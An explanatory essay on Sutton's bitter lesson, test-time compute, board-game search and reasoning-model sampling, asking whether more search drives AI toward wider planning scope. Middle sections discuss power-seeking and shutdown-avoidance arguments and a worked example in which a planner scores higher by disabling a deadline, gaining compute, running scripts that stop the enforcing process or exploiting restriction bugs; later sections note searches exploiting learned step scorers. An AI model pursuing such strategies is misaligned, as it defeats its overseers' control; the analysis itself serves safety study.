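# The Bitter Lesson, Test-Time Compute and the Scope of AI Planning

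## What the bitter lesson says and how it bears on planning

The bitter lesson is the claim that, in the history of artificial intelligence, general methods that use more computation beat methods with human knowledge built in, in the long run. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta and one of the founders of reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error), made this claim in a short essay in March 2019. He chiefly had two general methods in mind, search and learning. Search means generating candidate moves, answers or plans and choosing among them by some score or test. Learning means that a system adjusts to data or experience, so nobody has to write down what it should know.

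The bitter lesson began to apply to language models in a new way in late 2024. Until then, developers had improved these models mainly by using more computation in training. The reasoning models that followed are trained by reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before answering, and they also improve with more computation when answering, known as test-time compute. Some of this computation works much like search, since the model tries several approaches and drops the ones that fail.

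The bitter lesson raises a safety worry. If search wins whenever computation grows, and confining search to a single task handicaps it, then developers who keep their systems within a task will lose ground to developers who let them plan over wider parts of the world. Systems that plan more widely could find plans for gaining money and computers or for avoiding shutdown. Whether this conclusion follows depends on what Sutton's evidence covers.

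### The 2019 essay

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) bases his claim on a pattern he sees in seventy years of AI research. Researchers try to build knowledge into their systems, which always helps at first and is personally satisfying. Later the gains level off, and the added knowledge even holds back further progress. A breakthrough then comes from the opposite approach, which scales up computation through search and learning. The lesson is bitter because the approach that loses is the one researchers liked for its resemblance to their own thinking.

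The main reason for the bitter lesson is that the price of computation has fallen exponentially for decades. Most researchers work as though the amount available to them were fixed, which would make human knowledge almost the only way to improve their programs. Sutton gives no rate, but if the price halved every two years, for example, a three-year project would end with almost three times as much computation per dollar as it began with, and a ten-year project with 32 times as much. At that rate, a hand-written rule that doubles a program's effectiveness gains as much as two years of waiting. Sutton allows that a team could in principle both build in human knowledge and make use of more computation. In practice, he thinks, time spent on one is time not spent on the other, people become attached to their approach, and hand-built knowledge complicates a program in ways that make extra computation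 harder to use.

He gives four examples. In chess, massive, deep search defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Go followed the same course twenty years later, except that programs also learned to judge positions by playing against themselves. In a 1970s speech recognition competition sponsored by DARPA, the American defence research agency, statistical programs that did far more computation beat programs that encoded facts about words, phonemes and the vocal tract. In computer vision, researchers once had programs look for edges or other hand-designed features; deep neural networks build in only convolution (applying the same small filter everywhere in an image) and a few related assumptions, and they do much better.

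Of the essay's examples, only chess and Go involve search over plans. The speech and vision examples concern learning, so the historical support for scaling up search is narrower than the essay suggests.

Sutton draws two conclusions from the four cases. The first is that search and learning are the two methods that "seem to scale arbitrarily" with computation. The second is that researchers should stop building in simple ways of thinking about space, objects, symmetries or other agents, because the world's complexity is endless. He thinks they should build in only methods that let a system discover such things for itself.

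### Over what period, and compared with what

Sutton's claim has no time frame. In his notes on the essay, Michael Nielsen, a scientist and writer who presents himself as an outsider to the field, points out that "ultimately" could mean five years or a hundred, so the claim gives little guidance to someone choosing a method for the next decade. His main example is Deep Blue, the machine that beat Kasparov in 1997. It evaluated up to about 200 million positions per second, which fits Sutton's account. But it scored those positions using roughly 8,000 features, many of which its makers drew from expert knowledge of chess. One feature, which gave a rook partial credit for a file blocked by its own side's pawn if that pawn could capture, was critical in the second game of the match. Nielsen therefore calls Deep Blue a hybrid. He guesses, though he admits he has no evidence, that it would have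 trounced any 1997 system built like AlphaZero, the later DeepMind program that learned chess from its rules alone.

Deep Blue is consistent with Sutton's pattern, since he grants that human knowledge helps in the short term. But this concession makes the lesson hard to refute, because its defenders can predict that a purer method will overtake any hybrid that leads today.

Nielsen also points out that nobody uses deep learning to build an operating system or a pocket calculator, and that better algorithms based on human understanding have contributed far more to factoring large integers than faster machines have. He thinks that dismissing these as not AI problems defines AI as whatever hand-written methods do badly. He quotes a suggestion by Danilo Rezende of DeepMind that the lesson applies mostly where people's knowledge of a domain is weak or hard to express in mathematics. In parts of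 physics, by contrast, learning is close to hopeless until somebody builds the known symmetries into the network.

Within a week of the essay, the roboticist Rodney Brooks objected in *A Better Lesson* that human ingenuity was still needed as much as before, but in different places. Convolution is a human design, and without it a network would need many orders of magnitude more computation to learn that an object can appear anywhere in the picture. People also choose the architecture and training regime, write the labels, and design special chips for particular networks. As an example of building in too little, Brooks cites a network for self-driving cars that classified a stop sign with some tape on it as a 45 mph limit. The network lacked colour constancy and so had not learned that stop signs are red. He concludes that a solution should be judged by everything it uses, including human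 work, money and power.

His doubts about cost have held up less well than his point about design. In 2026 Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* found little hard evidence that larger language models would soon stop improving, though it reported on people who expect them to. His account of human effort still holds. If that effort never disappears but only moves, some of it can go into deciding what a system may do, and none of Sutton's historical examples shows effort spent there to have been a mistake.

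The lesson is also harder to apply to language models, because people wrote nearly everything they learn from. Anna Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, separates a "soft" reading of the essay, that approaches relying on human knowledge have historically lost to approaches relying on computation, from a "hard" one, that scale is all anybody needs. She argues that the analogy with games fails for language. A Go program can produce endless new games without human effort. A language model can produce more summaries to learn the form of a summary, but the facts in them have to keep coming from people.

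### Sutton on language models

Sutton does not see language models as a clear confirmation of his thesis. In the September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel told him that people use his essay to justify scaling up language models. Sutton replied that these models do use massive computation but also build in a great deal of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would make language models another example of the lesson. Patel asked why one could not start from a language model and add experience afterwards. Sutton said this was possible in principle, but that in every earlier case people who started from human knowledge became locked into it and lost to those whose methods really scaled.

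Sutton made an exception for mathematics, which he told Patel is closer to "standard planning", because a system can have the goal of finding a proof and work out consequences by computation, whereas it has to learn about the empirical world by acting in it. He developed this idea in June 2026, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*. He argued that discovery requires producing different options (variation), testing them (evaluation) and keeping what works (selective retention). A plain language model provides variation but lacks evaluation. AlphaProof, which writes proofs that a computer can check, and Claude Code, which writes programs and runs them, do have an evaluation loop, and Sutton counts them among systems capable of true discovery. By his standard, a language model with a checker that scores its candidates, such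 as a test suite or proof assistant, is doing search.

Sutton himself favours planning that is not confined to single tasks. When Patel asked about game-playing systems that need separate training for each game, Sutton answered that an agent should be like a person, who lives in one world, and that chess and Atari games are different states of that world, not different tasks. Oak Lab, the company he co-founded in 2026, aims to build an agent that learns and plans in real time, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*. However, at a lecture reported by The Tech (2026), he conceded that he could not yet show large-scale examples of his architecture, OaK, because reliable continual learning does not exist yet.

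Sutton also claims less for the lesson than many who cite it. He told Patel that it is an empirical observation about seventy years of history and need not hold for the next seventy.

### From the lesson to wider planning

A system's plan space is the set of plans it could consider. It depends on the system's available actions, its model of the world and its horizon, which is how many steps ahead it looks. The system's scope is the part of the world that its plans may use or change in doing the task. The argument from the lesson to the safety worry uses these terms and has five premises.

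1. General methods that use more computation win in the long run over methods into which people have built their own knowledge.
2. Limits on a system's scope are also restrictions that people build in, so they too lose in the long run.
3. Test-time compute rewards search: a system that can generate and check more candidates gets better results.
4. Competition among developers therefore favours systems with wider plan spaces.
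5. Wide plan spaces contain instrumental strategies, steps such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown that help with many different goals, and a strong search will find them and use them.

The premise about competition has some support independent of Sutton. Customers pay for software agents that choose and carry out their own actions, and some researchers want general planners for their own sake. According to Transformer, Yann LeCun's company AMI Labs aims to build models of cause and effect that would let an agent simulate an action's outcome before taking it, in both physical and non-physical settings. So far this works only for fairly short and specific tasks.

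The step about instrumental strategies is the oldest part of the argument. Stephen Omohundro made an early case for it in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it its standard form in 2012. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have made it central to their case that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Bostrom argued, roughly, that certain intermediate goals would raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

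In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, David Thorstad (2026) argues that even if a step would help with many goals, it does not follow that agents will take it, because agents usually care about several things at once. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the law. He adds that Bostrom's conclusion, even if true, would not show that AI threatens human existence, because that would require agents to seek power to a degree that permanently disempowers humanity. Very few people who want money want anything like that.

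The case for Bostrom's inference has a mathematical branch as well, and Thorstad examines its leading example, a 2021 paper by Alexander Turner and colleagues. They model an agent that moves between a finite number of states, collects a reward R in each, and discounts later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1. The power of a state s is

Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)],

where V* is the value of the best possible course of action from s onwards and E is an average over the reward functions that the agent might have. Subtracting R(s) removes any credit for the present state, and the fraction in front keeps the quantity finite as γ approaches 1. Turner and colleagues prove that if the futures open from one state include a relabelled copy of the futures open from another, the state with more options has at least as much power under most ways of shuffling the rewards among the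 states. Shutdown is a state that leads only to itself. It offers a single future, and so for most shufflings the best course avoids it.

Thorstad answers by imagining that a large closed network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, replaces the shutdown state. The agent can never leave this network, but it offers more futures than the rest of the environment, so the same theorem implies that most agents will enter it and stay. Anyone who replies that a sophisticated agent would see those states as much alike has stopped counting options, which is how the theorem reached its result about shutdown. A second objection is that even if most rearrangements of an agent's values would favour avoiding shutdown, this tells us little about an agent whose values came from training. Thorstad's respect for old ladies, similarly, was not picked at random from all the attitudes he might have had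 towards them.

These objections seriously weaken the inference from "most reward functions" to "most agents". They do less to weaken the premise about wide plan spaces, the weaker half of which is only that a search could find useful instrumental steps. Thorstad accepts that half. The main question is whether a system that finds such a step will reject it. His evidence on this is his own exchange with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which refused to consider infecting people with tumours to speed up a cure for cancer. The exchange shows how a model answers when a philosopher describes the plan to it, but it is weak evidence about what a system would do if its own search found a less shocking plan with a high score.

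### Restrictions on method and restrictions on scope

The premise that limits on scope lose in the long run does not distinguish between restrictions on method and restrictions on scope. A method restriction, such as a hand-written rule for choosing candidates, limits how a system searches. A scope restriction, such as a fixed list of actions or a short horizon, limits what it searches over. Deep Blue's rule about rooks and pawns restricted its method, and the rules of chess restricted its scope. However many positions it evaluated, it could not consider actions outside the game, such as ordering more chips or unsettling Kasparov.

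In all four of Sutton's examples, researchers lifted restrictions on method while the task stayed the same. The programs still played chess or Go, transcribed speech, or labelled images. His history therefore gives no direct evidence on whether widening the scope improves performance, so the premise that it does needs a separate argument.

Scoped search keeps the plan space within the task however much computation the system uses. It is consistent with everything in Sutton's essay so long as the system may learn freely inside that boundary. One argument against scoping is that whoever lists the permitted actions is guessing what will matter for the task, and the history of AI is full of such guesses that turned out badly. This argument is strongest against a hand-built model of the world. A warehouse model that represents only shelves and robots keeps the plans inside the warehouse, but it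 also encodes somebody's theory of how warehouses work, and Sutton says not to build in ideas about space, objects and other agents. If delays mostly come from the workers, who are missing from the model, a planner that learns its own model will do better. The argument does not apply to a list of actions that only states what the user wants. Someone who asks for the fastest delivery route on public roads is not relying on a theory of routing that could be wrong, and a route across a neighbour's garden does not meet the request, however fast it is.

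An invented example separates the effect of computation from the effect of scope. A planner has to deliver a sales forecast before a deadline. It can collect data, fit a model or test the model. Each plan has four steps and can repeat actions, so there are 3^4 = 81 plans. The planner can calculate each plan's chance of success exactly, and the best plan succeeds 70% of the time. The developer then adds two actions, obtaining extra computing power and switching off the deadline. There are now 5^4 = 625 plans, and the best one, which uses both new actions, succeeds 90% of the time.

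The three original actions allow only 81 plans. Once the planner has scored them all, a thousand times the computation returns the same plan and the same 70%. The instrumental strategy became available when a developer added the two new actions to the list.

The value of the longer list depends on computation. Suppose only one plan reaches 90%, only one reaches 70%, and the planner can score only 81 plans drawn at random from the 625. It then has a 13% chance of finding the best plan, and about three times in four it misses both good ones. With so little computation, the developer should keep the short list. With enough to score all 625, the longer list improves the best result by twenty percentage points. The argument from competition therefore has some force, since more computation makes a wide scope more tempting, though not necessary. The developer also has intermediate choices. Adding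 only the extra computing power, up to a fixed allowance, gives 4^4 = 256 plans, none of which changes the deadline.

The horizon is a separate limit. A planner with all five actions but a horizon of one step has five plans, and obtaining computing power is a poor one because it uses up the only step without producing a forecast. Instrumental steps bring their benefits later, so a planner has to look far enough ahead to include those benefits.

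This example is similar to Thorstad's bank robber. If switching off the deadline lowers a plan's score by more than twenty points, the planner goes back to a plan that leaves the deadline alone, although the 90% plan is still in its plan space. If the checker records only whether a usable forecast arrived, there is no penalty for switching off the deadline.

Computation and scope are no longer separate when a system can widen its own set of actions. If one of the three original actions becomes "write and run a script", with, say, a thousand scripts to choose from, the list still has three entries, but each step has 1,002 options and four steps give about a trillion plans. If one of those scripts stops the process that enforces the deadline, more computation lets the planner find the instrumental strategy, though no developer decided to allow it. An action that sends messages to people who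 can change the settings has a similar effect, as does a bug in the software meant to restrict the planner to its list. A fixed scope therefore needs a list whose entries cannot produce new actions and a barrier that the planner's actions cannot alter. The rules of a board game meet both conditions, since no sequence of legal moves adds a new kind of move.

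## Chess, Go and Hex: more search inside fixed rules

Board games are the clearest example of search growing within fixed rules. Between 1997 and 2019, developers removed one kind of human input after another from game programs. The programs matched or beat their predecessors each time, but none of these changes gave them a new kind of move.

### From Deep Blue to AlphaZero

IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov by 3½ to 2½ in 1997, a year after losing to him. It used alpha-beta search, the standard method of chess programs for decades. Alpha-beta search follows lines of play several moves ahead, scores the final positions, and works backwards assuming that each side picks its best move. To save time, it abandons a move as soon as one reply proves it worse than a move already examined. Deep Blue spread the work over 480 special-purpose chips and searched 200 million positions per second, nearly 300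 times as many as the roughly 700,000 reached by an earlier machine from some of the same engineers. Its scoring was made by hand, and the designers set out to put every evaluation term they could find in chess books onto the chip.

This approach failed in Go. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), the game is so subtle that no scientist found successful rules of thumb for it. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, replaced the hand-written evaluation with learning from databases of human games. AlphaGo Zero, which followed in 2017, did without the human games too and learned only by playing against itself.

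*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, which applied the same method to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go with almost no adjustment for each game. AlphaZero also used less built-in knowledge of Go than AlphaGo Zero. A Go position keeps its value when the board is rotated or reflected, and AlphaGo Zero had used this symmetry to turn each training position into eight. Chess has no such symmetry, since pawns only move forward, so AlphaZero did not use it in any of the three games. It still won 60 of 100 games of Go against a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days.

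Silver and colleagues gave a short list of the human input that remained. The network's input had the shape of the board. The typical number of legal moves determined how much the program experimented, and games that ran too long counted as draws. Most importantly, AlphaZero had perfect knowledge of the rules, so it could determine the legal moves, the position after each move, and who had won. In chess, the network chose from 4,672 possible moves, each defined by a starting square and a way of moving from it, and the program set the probability of any illegal move to zero. AlphaZero could only consider plans that were sequences of these moves.

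### How a learned network guides a search

AlphaZero's network takes a position and outputs a policy and a value. The policy gives each move a probability, which serves as a first guess at which moves are worth examining. The value estimates how the game will end. The program uses both in Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Each round of the search, called a simulation, has three steps.

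1. Selection. Starting from the current position, the program walks down the tree, at each point taking the move with the highest score. The score rises with the move's average value so far and with its policy probability, and falls as the program visits the move more often.
2. Expansion. When the walk reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the program adds it and runs the network on it once, which gives a value and a policy for the moves that follow.
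3. Backup. The program passes the new value back up the path and updates the average value and visit count of every move along it.

The selection score has a simple form. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, give it as roughly

score = Q + 1.25 × P × √N / (1 + n),

where Q is the move's average value on a scale from 0 to 1, P its policy probability, n the number of visits to it, and N the number of visits to all moves from that position. (In their full formula the 1.25 grows slowly during very long searches.) Suppose that after 100 simulations move A has a policy probability of 0.7, an average value of 0.60 and 87 visits, while move B has 0.3, 0.45 and 13. A scores 0.60 + 8.75/88, about 0.70. B scores 0.45 + 3.75/14, about 0.72, so the next simulation examines B, even though B looks worse so far. If B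 keeps disappointing, its visits will raise n and the search will return to A. In a match, AlphaZero plays the move with the most visits.

The search also produces training targets for the network. After each game AlphaZero plays against itself, training adjusts the policy towards the share of search visits each move received, and the value towards the game's result. The improved network makes the search stronger, which produces better targets for the next round. In training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations per move and played 44 million games of chess in nine hours on 5,000 of Google's own AI chips. The rules determined the result of each game, and no person judged any positions.

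### Fewer positions and better judgement

AlphaZero's opponent in chess was Stockfish 8, an open-source program that had won the 2016 Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), the main tournament for chess programs. Stockfish 8 scored positions as Deep Blue did, by adding up weighted, human-designed features such as pawn structure, king safety and trapped pieces. It also had a book of openings, a table of perfect play for endgames with few pieces, and a large set of rules for deciding which lines to cut short.

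In their 2017 chess match, AlphaZero searched 80,000 positions per second and Stockfish searched 70 million. At one minute per move, AlphaZero could search about 4.8 million positions before each move, while Stockfish could search 4.2 billion. AlphaZero won 28 of the 100 games and drew the rest. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018), in *AlphaZero*, reported a longer match with three hours per side and 15 extra seconds for each move. In that match, AlphaZero searched 60,000 positions per second and Stockfish roughly 60 million. AlphaZero won 155 of the 1,000 games and lost six.

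Silver and colleagues give two reasons why the smaller search won. First, the policy network sent it to the most promising lines, so it wasted few evaluations. Second, a neural network sometimes misjudges a position badly, but Monte Carlo tree search averages over many positions, so these errors tend to cancel. Alpha-beta search always passes the most extreme score up the tree, so a single estimate that is far too high can decide the move. AlphaZero also gained more from extra thinking time than Stockfish did.

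AlphaZero's match against Stockfish fits Sutton's account of chess and Go, because AlphaZero also relied on heavy computation. It examined about a thousandth as many positions as Stockfish but did far more arithmetic to judge each one, using four specialised AI chips while Stockfish ran on ordinary processors. Each program ran on the kind of hardware its developers had designed it for. Much of AlphaZero's computation also took place in training, before the match.

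### Removing the rules from the search

MuZero, AlphaZero's 2019 successor, removed the rules of the game from the search. AlphaZero's search had used them to work out the position after a move, exclude illegal moves, and recognise the end of the game. Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced all three uses with a learned model.

MuZero first turns what it observes, such as a Go board or a video-game screen, into a list of numbers called a hidden state. A second part of the network takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state. A third part predicts the policy and value. The search then runs much as before, but over hidden states. These states need not resemble the board, because the network is trained only to predict rewards, values and policies accurately.

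MuZero slightly exceeded AlphaZero at Go, with a smaller network, and matched it at chess and shogi. Its learned model also worked well with much more search than it had trained with. When Schrittwieser and colleagues raised the thinking time in Go from about 0.1 seconds per move to 10, MuZero still matched a search that used the true rules.

MuZero still used some human input, since the game supplied the list of legal moves at the root of the search tree, where MuZero chooses a real move. Deeper in the tree it could consider illegal moves, though the network soon learned not to predict moves that never occurred in its games. MuZero shows that a developer can drop a hand-built model of the world, as Sutton recommends, and still keep a fixed list of permitted actions. It stayed within its scope because the list restricted its real moves, even though its internal model developed without that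 restriction.

### Stockfish with a learned evaluator

AlphaZero never entered the TCEC, but volunteers built Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on its design. Leela beat Stockfish in the 2019 final by 53.5 to 46.5 and won another final against it the following year. Around this time, the specialised engines seemed obsolete.

Stockfish recovered by adopting the part of AlphaZero that its own design lacked, a neural network to score positions. It had already narrowly won back the title in the summer of 2020 with a version from June. Stockfish 12, released that September, used a small network of a type that Yu Nasu had invented in 2018 for shogi. Each move changes only a few of the network's inputs, so the program can update the previous calculation instead of starting again. This makes the network fast enough on an ordinary processor for alpha-beta search to keep its speed. Stockfish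 12 reportedly won ten times as many pairs of games against its predecessor as it lost. In 2023 the developers deleted the hand-written evaluation altogether.

Stockfish still uses alpha-beta search with many human-designed shortcuts, and its developers keep adding to them. They accept a change only if it does better over tens of thousands of test games. Volunteers run these games on their own computers, and the total has passed ten billion. Human effort has shifted from judging positions to proposing ways to search, much as one would expect from Brooks's objection to Sutton, and developers use computation to select among the proposals.

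Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* reports that Stockfish won the 2026 final by 59 to 41, its twelfth title in a row. The newcomer Reckless took the place of Leela, the runner-up in the previous six seasons. The current leader is therefore a program that can only play chess, with a learned evaluator inside a hand-tuned search. The learned evaluator replaced a hand-written one, which had restricted the program's method. Limiting its scope to chess did no harm, because nothing outside the board could have helped it win by the rules.

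### What Jones measured in Hex

Famous programs differ from each other in many ways, but Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, varied computation and difficulty separately. He used Hex, in which two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, each trying to connect two opposite sides. The rules are simple and the board can be any size, so the difficulty is easy to adjust.

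Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style programs on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. Their networks ranged from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. He saved 2,800 copies at intervals during training, and on each board every copy played every other 1,024 times. He turned the results into Elo ratings, a scale on which the difference between two players predicts how often one beats the other. He set zero at perfect play, using an existing program that plays Hex perfectly on boards up to 9×9. The training took about 500 hours on single consumer graphics cards.

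Strength rose smoothly with training computation. In the middle of the range, ten times as much computation added about 500 Elo points, so a program with twice its opponent's computation won about two games in three. Jones notes that a crude model gives the same figure. If each player draws random numbers in proportion to its computation and the highest number wins, the player with twice the computation wins two times in three. He says the agreement may be a coincidence.

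Perfect play needed about seven times as much computation for each step up in board size. Six steps separate 3×3 from 9×9, so the largest board needed roughly 7^6, or about 118,000, times as much as the smallest. Results from small boards also predicted those from larger ones, and the error shrank as Jones included more boards. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes later work by Neumann and Gros that found similar scaling with training computation in Connect Four and Pentago.

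Jones then varied the test-time search on the 9×9 board from one position per move to 512. Each tenfold increase in training compute let a program play equally well with about 15 times less test-time compute. For example, if a program searches 300 positions per move, a version with ten times the training would need only 20 to match it, assuming the network stays the same size. A second tenfold increase would reduce the 20 to just over one. At one position per move, the minimum, the program relies on the network's output alone.

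The rate also indicates when extra training reduces total compute. Suppose a developer uses an amount of compute T for training and expects to use S for answering over the program's life. Training with ten times as much compute adds 9T and saves 14/15 of S, so it reduces the total once S exceeds about 9.6T. A program that many people will use should therefore train longer, while one for a few hard problems should search more. Jones had expected search to need much less compute than training. He attributes the near-even exchange to the fact that a search only has to find a good move in one position, whereas training has to improve play across all of them.

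Results from one game on one board size are too thin to justify applying the figure of 15 to other systems. But if training can replace test-time search at all, limiting that search does little to limit what a system can do, since its developer can compensate with more training. MuZero also suggests this, since it played Atari video games well even with a single simulation per move. More training can't compensate for a limit on scope in the same way, because it doesn't add moves to the list the system can choose from.

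### Useful strategies that stayed on the board

Chess has its own instrumental strategies. Extra pieces help with nearly every plan for winning, and so does mobility, the freedom to move pieces to many squares. King safety is the closest chess equivalent of avoiding shutdown. AlphaZero found these strategies for itself. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler, whom Silver and colleagues quote, described AlphaZero's style as maximising the mobility of its own pieces and restricting the opponent's. It put less weight on material than people do and gave up pieces early for advantages that came much later. The counterpart in Go is territory, which is also part of the goal because it counts towards the final score.

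The program therefore learned to gather resources and keep its options open, as the theory of instrumental strategies predicts for a strong planner. Its horizon was long, since its value estimate covered the rest of the game. But the resources and options were all inside the game. Deep Blue's engineers multiplied the number of positions searched by hundreds, Schrittwieser and colleagues multiplied MuZero's thinking time by a hundred, and Jones multiplied training computation by about a hundred thousand between his smallest and largest boards. None of the extra computation produced a plan that reached outside the game, because no sequence of legal moves leads there.

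AlphaZero stayed inside the game because the rules gave it no way to leave, so its behavior is not evidence of whether a system that could leave would do so. We can conclude only that, in these games, more search made programs better at their task without expanding the scope the rules had set.

### Simulators and complete rules

One objection is that games are unusually self-contained. A chess program can try a move on an internal board with very little computation, see exactly what follows, and know for certain who won at the end, but most tasks allow none of this. Schrittwieser and colleagues themselves note that planners that depend on exact rules or an accurate simulator cannot be applied directly to robotics, industrial control or intelligent assistants.

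MuZero answers part of the objection, since it learned its own model. But in the Atari experiments it learned that model from 20 billion frames of play, and the video games that produced those frames were exact and took little compute to run. Search also helped less in Atari than in Go. The gains levelled off at around 100 simulations per move, which Schrittwieser and colleagues tentatively attributed to a less accurate model. Where a model is poor, more search inside it soon stops helping, and a developer has to improve the model by collecting more data about the world. Collecting data is itself an action, so competition could push towards a wider scope in this way even if search itself does not.

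The completeness of the rules matters at least as much for safety. Even game rules take care to program correctly, and Jones chose Hex partly because chess, Go and shogi have collected minor rules, such as castling, that make programs more complex and prone to bugs. Still, the rules of chess cover every case. A developer can include "send a message" in an email assistant's permitted actions, but no rulebook specifies which messages belong to the task.

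## Reasoning models: what more computation at answer time buys

Unlike a chess program, a language model has no list of legal moves. It can write any token (a word or part of a word) at each step, and no rulebook determines whether it has won. Until late 2024, people mostly had it write one answer from beginning to end. Developers now use more computation on each answer, mainly by drawing many answers and keeping the best one, searching a tree of partial answers, or training the model to write a longer chain of thought. None of these methods gives the model anything new to act on. How much they help depends on how well a checker can tell a good answer from a bad one.

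### Many answers and one checker

Best-of-N sampling is the simplest way to spend test-time compute. Suppose a model has a probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and N attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one correct answer is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If a model solves a problem on 1% of attempts, its chance of solving it at least once is about 63% in 100 independent attempts and about 99% in 460, which take 460 times as much computation as one attempt. But on average only about five of the 460 answers will be correct, so the extra attempts are useful only if a checker can recognise a correct answer.

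Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured these two requirements separately. They call the share of problems that at least one attempt solves "coverage", and the ability to pick out correct attempts "precision". One benchmark was SWE-bench Lite, a set of real problem reports from software projects, where a solution has to pass the project's own tests. An open model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt each and 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt. Five attempts per problem with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% for about $11 in total, while one attempt with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51.

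Coverage often rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of attempts, so each tenfold increase in attempts added a similar amount. The formula above produces this pattern if problems differ in difficulty. For example, if a quarter of a test's problems have p = 0.1, a quarter 0.01, a quarter 0.001 and a quarter 0.0001, ten attempts per problem would solve about 19% of them, a hundred 43%, a thousand 68% and ten thousand 91%. Each tenfold increase in attempts solves most of the next-hardest quarter.

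If a model has practically no chance of solving a problem in one attempt, repeated attempts don't help. Brown and colleagues tested eight Pythia models on programming contest problems, and none solved a single problem in 10,000 attempts at each, probably because they had seen little code in training.

In mathematics, picking out a correct answer was harder than generating one. On MATH, a set of competition problems for high-school students, the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one correct answer for 82.9% of problems with 100 attempts and for 98.44% with 10,000. Brown and colleagues then selected one answer per problem without knowing the solution, either by majority vote or with a reward model, a network trained to score answers. Over the same range of attempts, the largest improvement from any of these methods was from 40.50% to 41.41%. A majority vote can't find a rare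 correct answer, because it picks the most common one. A better checker might have found more of them, since other evidence suggests that correct answers usually come from sound reasoning. On an easier set of problems, Brown and colleagues read 105 chains of thought that had led to correct answers, and over 90% were sound.

Automatic checkers also make mistakes. In SWE-bench Lite, 11.3% of the problems had tests that gave inconsistent results for the same solution. In the programming contest set, the tests rejected at least one known correct solution for 35 of 122 problems. A developer without good tests will gain much less than the rise from 15.9% to 56% suggests.

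A system with a perfect checker and unlimited time wouldn't have to learn anything, because it could try every possible answer until one passed. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (Achille and Soatto, 2025) starts from this observation. The time needed grows exponentially with the length of the answer, so an answer of 40 bits could take 2^40, or about a trillion, attempts. Achille and Soatto prove that training speeds up this search, and that the logarithm of the largest possible speed-up equals the information that the training data share with the solution. If the data supply 30 of the 40 bits, about a thousand candidates remain. Search and learning, Sutton's two general methods, can therefore substitute for each other wherever a checker exists. Achille and Soatto warn that a model with enough computation could become a "savant" that solves problems by brute force and learns no strategy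 it could use elsewhere.

### Tree search over steps

Best-of-N sampling wastes computation finishing answers that went wrong in the first line. Suppose a problem takes four steps, and the model gets each of them right one time in ten. A whole answer is then right one time in 10,000. If a perfect checker could confirm each step, the model would need about ten tries per step, or 40 in all. Tree search is meant to reduce computation in this way by scoring unfinished answers and continuing only the promising ones. It needs a process reward model, which scores individual steps.

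Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, compared several kinds of search on the MATH problems, using versions of Google's PaLM 2. They first trained a model to score each solution step using a public set of human judgements, but even best-of-N sampling easily exploited the scorer's mistakes. They then replaced the human judgements with computation, having the model finish the solution many times from each step and training the scorer to predict the share of correct results.

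They tested two kinds of tree search with this scorer. Beam search generates several candidates for the first step, keeps the best, generates several continuations of each, and repeats until the solutions are complete. Lookahead search also plays out up to three further steps before scoring a candidate, which makes it more like AlphaZero's method. Beam search clearly beat best-of-N sampling at small budgets, but its advantage shrank as the budget grew to 256 answers, and it often fell behind. Lookahead search, the most powerful method, generally did worst.

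Snell and colleagues think the stronger searches exploited the step scorer. Some high-scoring solutions ended in repetitive, uninformative steps, and others stopped after one or two steps. On easy problems, accuracy fell as beam search's budget grew. Beam search consistently beat best-of-N sampling on problems of moderate difficulty, but no method made much progress on the hardest fifth. AlphaZero's search could reach positions that the rules of the game scored exactly, whereas a search over written solutions had only the learned scorer to guide it until it finished.

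They also trained a model to revise its own answers repeatedly. Its answers improved over a series of revisions, but about 38% of the correct ones became wrong at the next revision, so the researchers still needed a way to choose among the versions. Spending the whole budget on revisions worked best on easy problems, while a mixture of revisions and fresh attempts worked best on harder ones. Choosing the method by difficulty matched best-of-N sampling with as little as a quarter of the computation, not counting the 2,048 attempts per problem that they used to estimate difficulty.

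Additional test-time compute could let a smaller model beat one about 14 times larger on problems the smaller model already solved fairly often. On the hardest problems, extra training compute was more effective.

### Longer chains of thought

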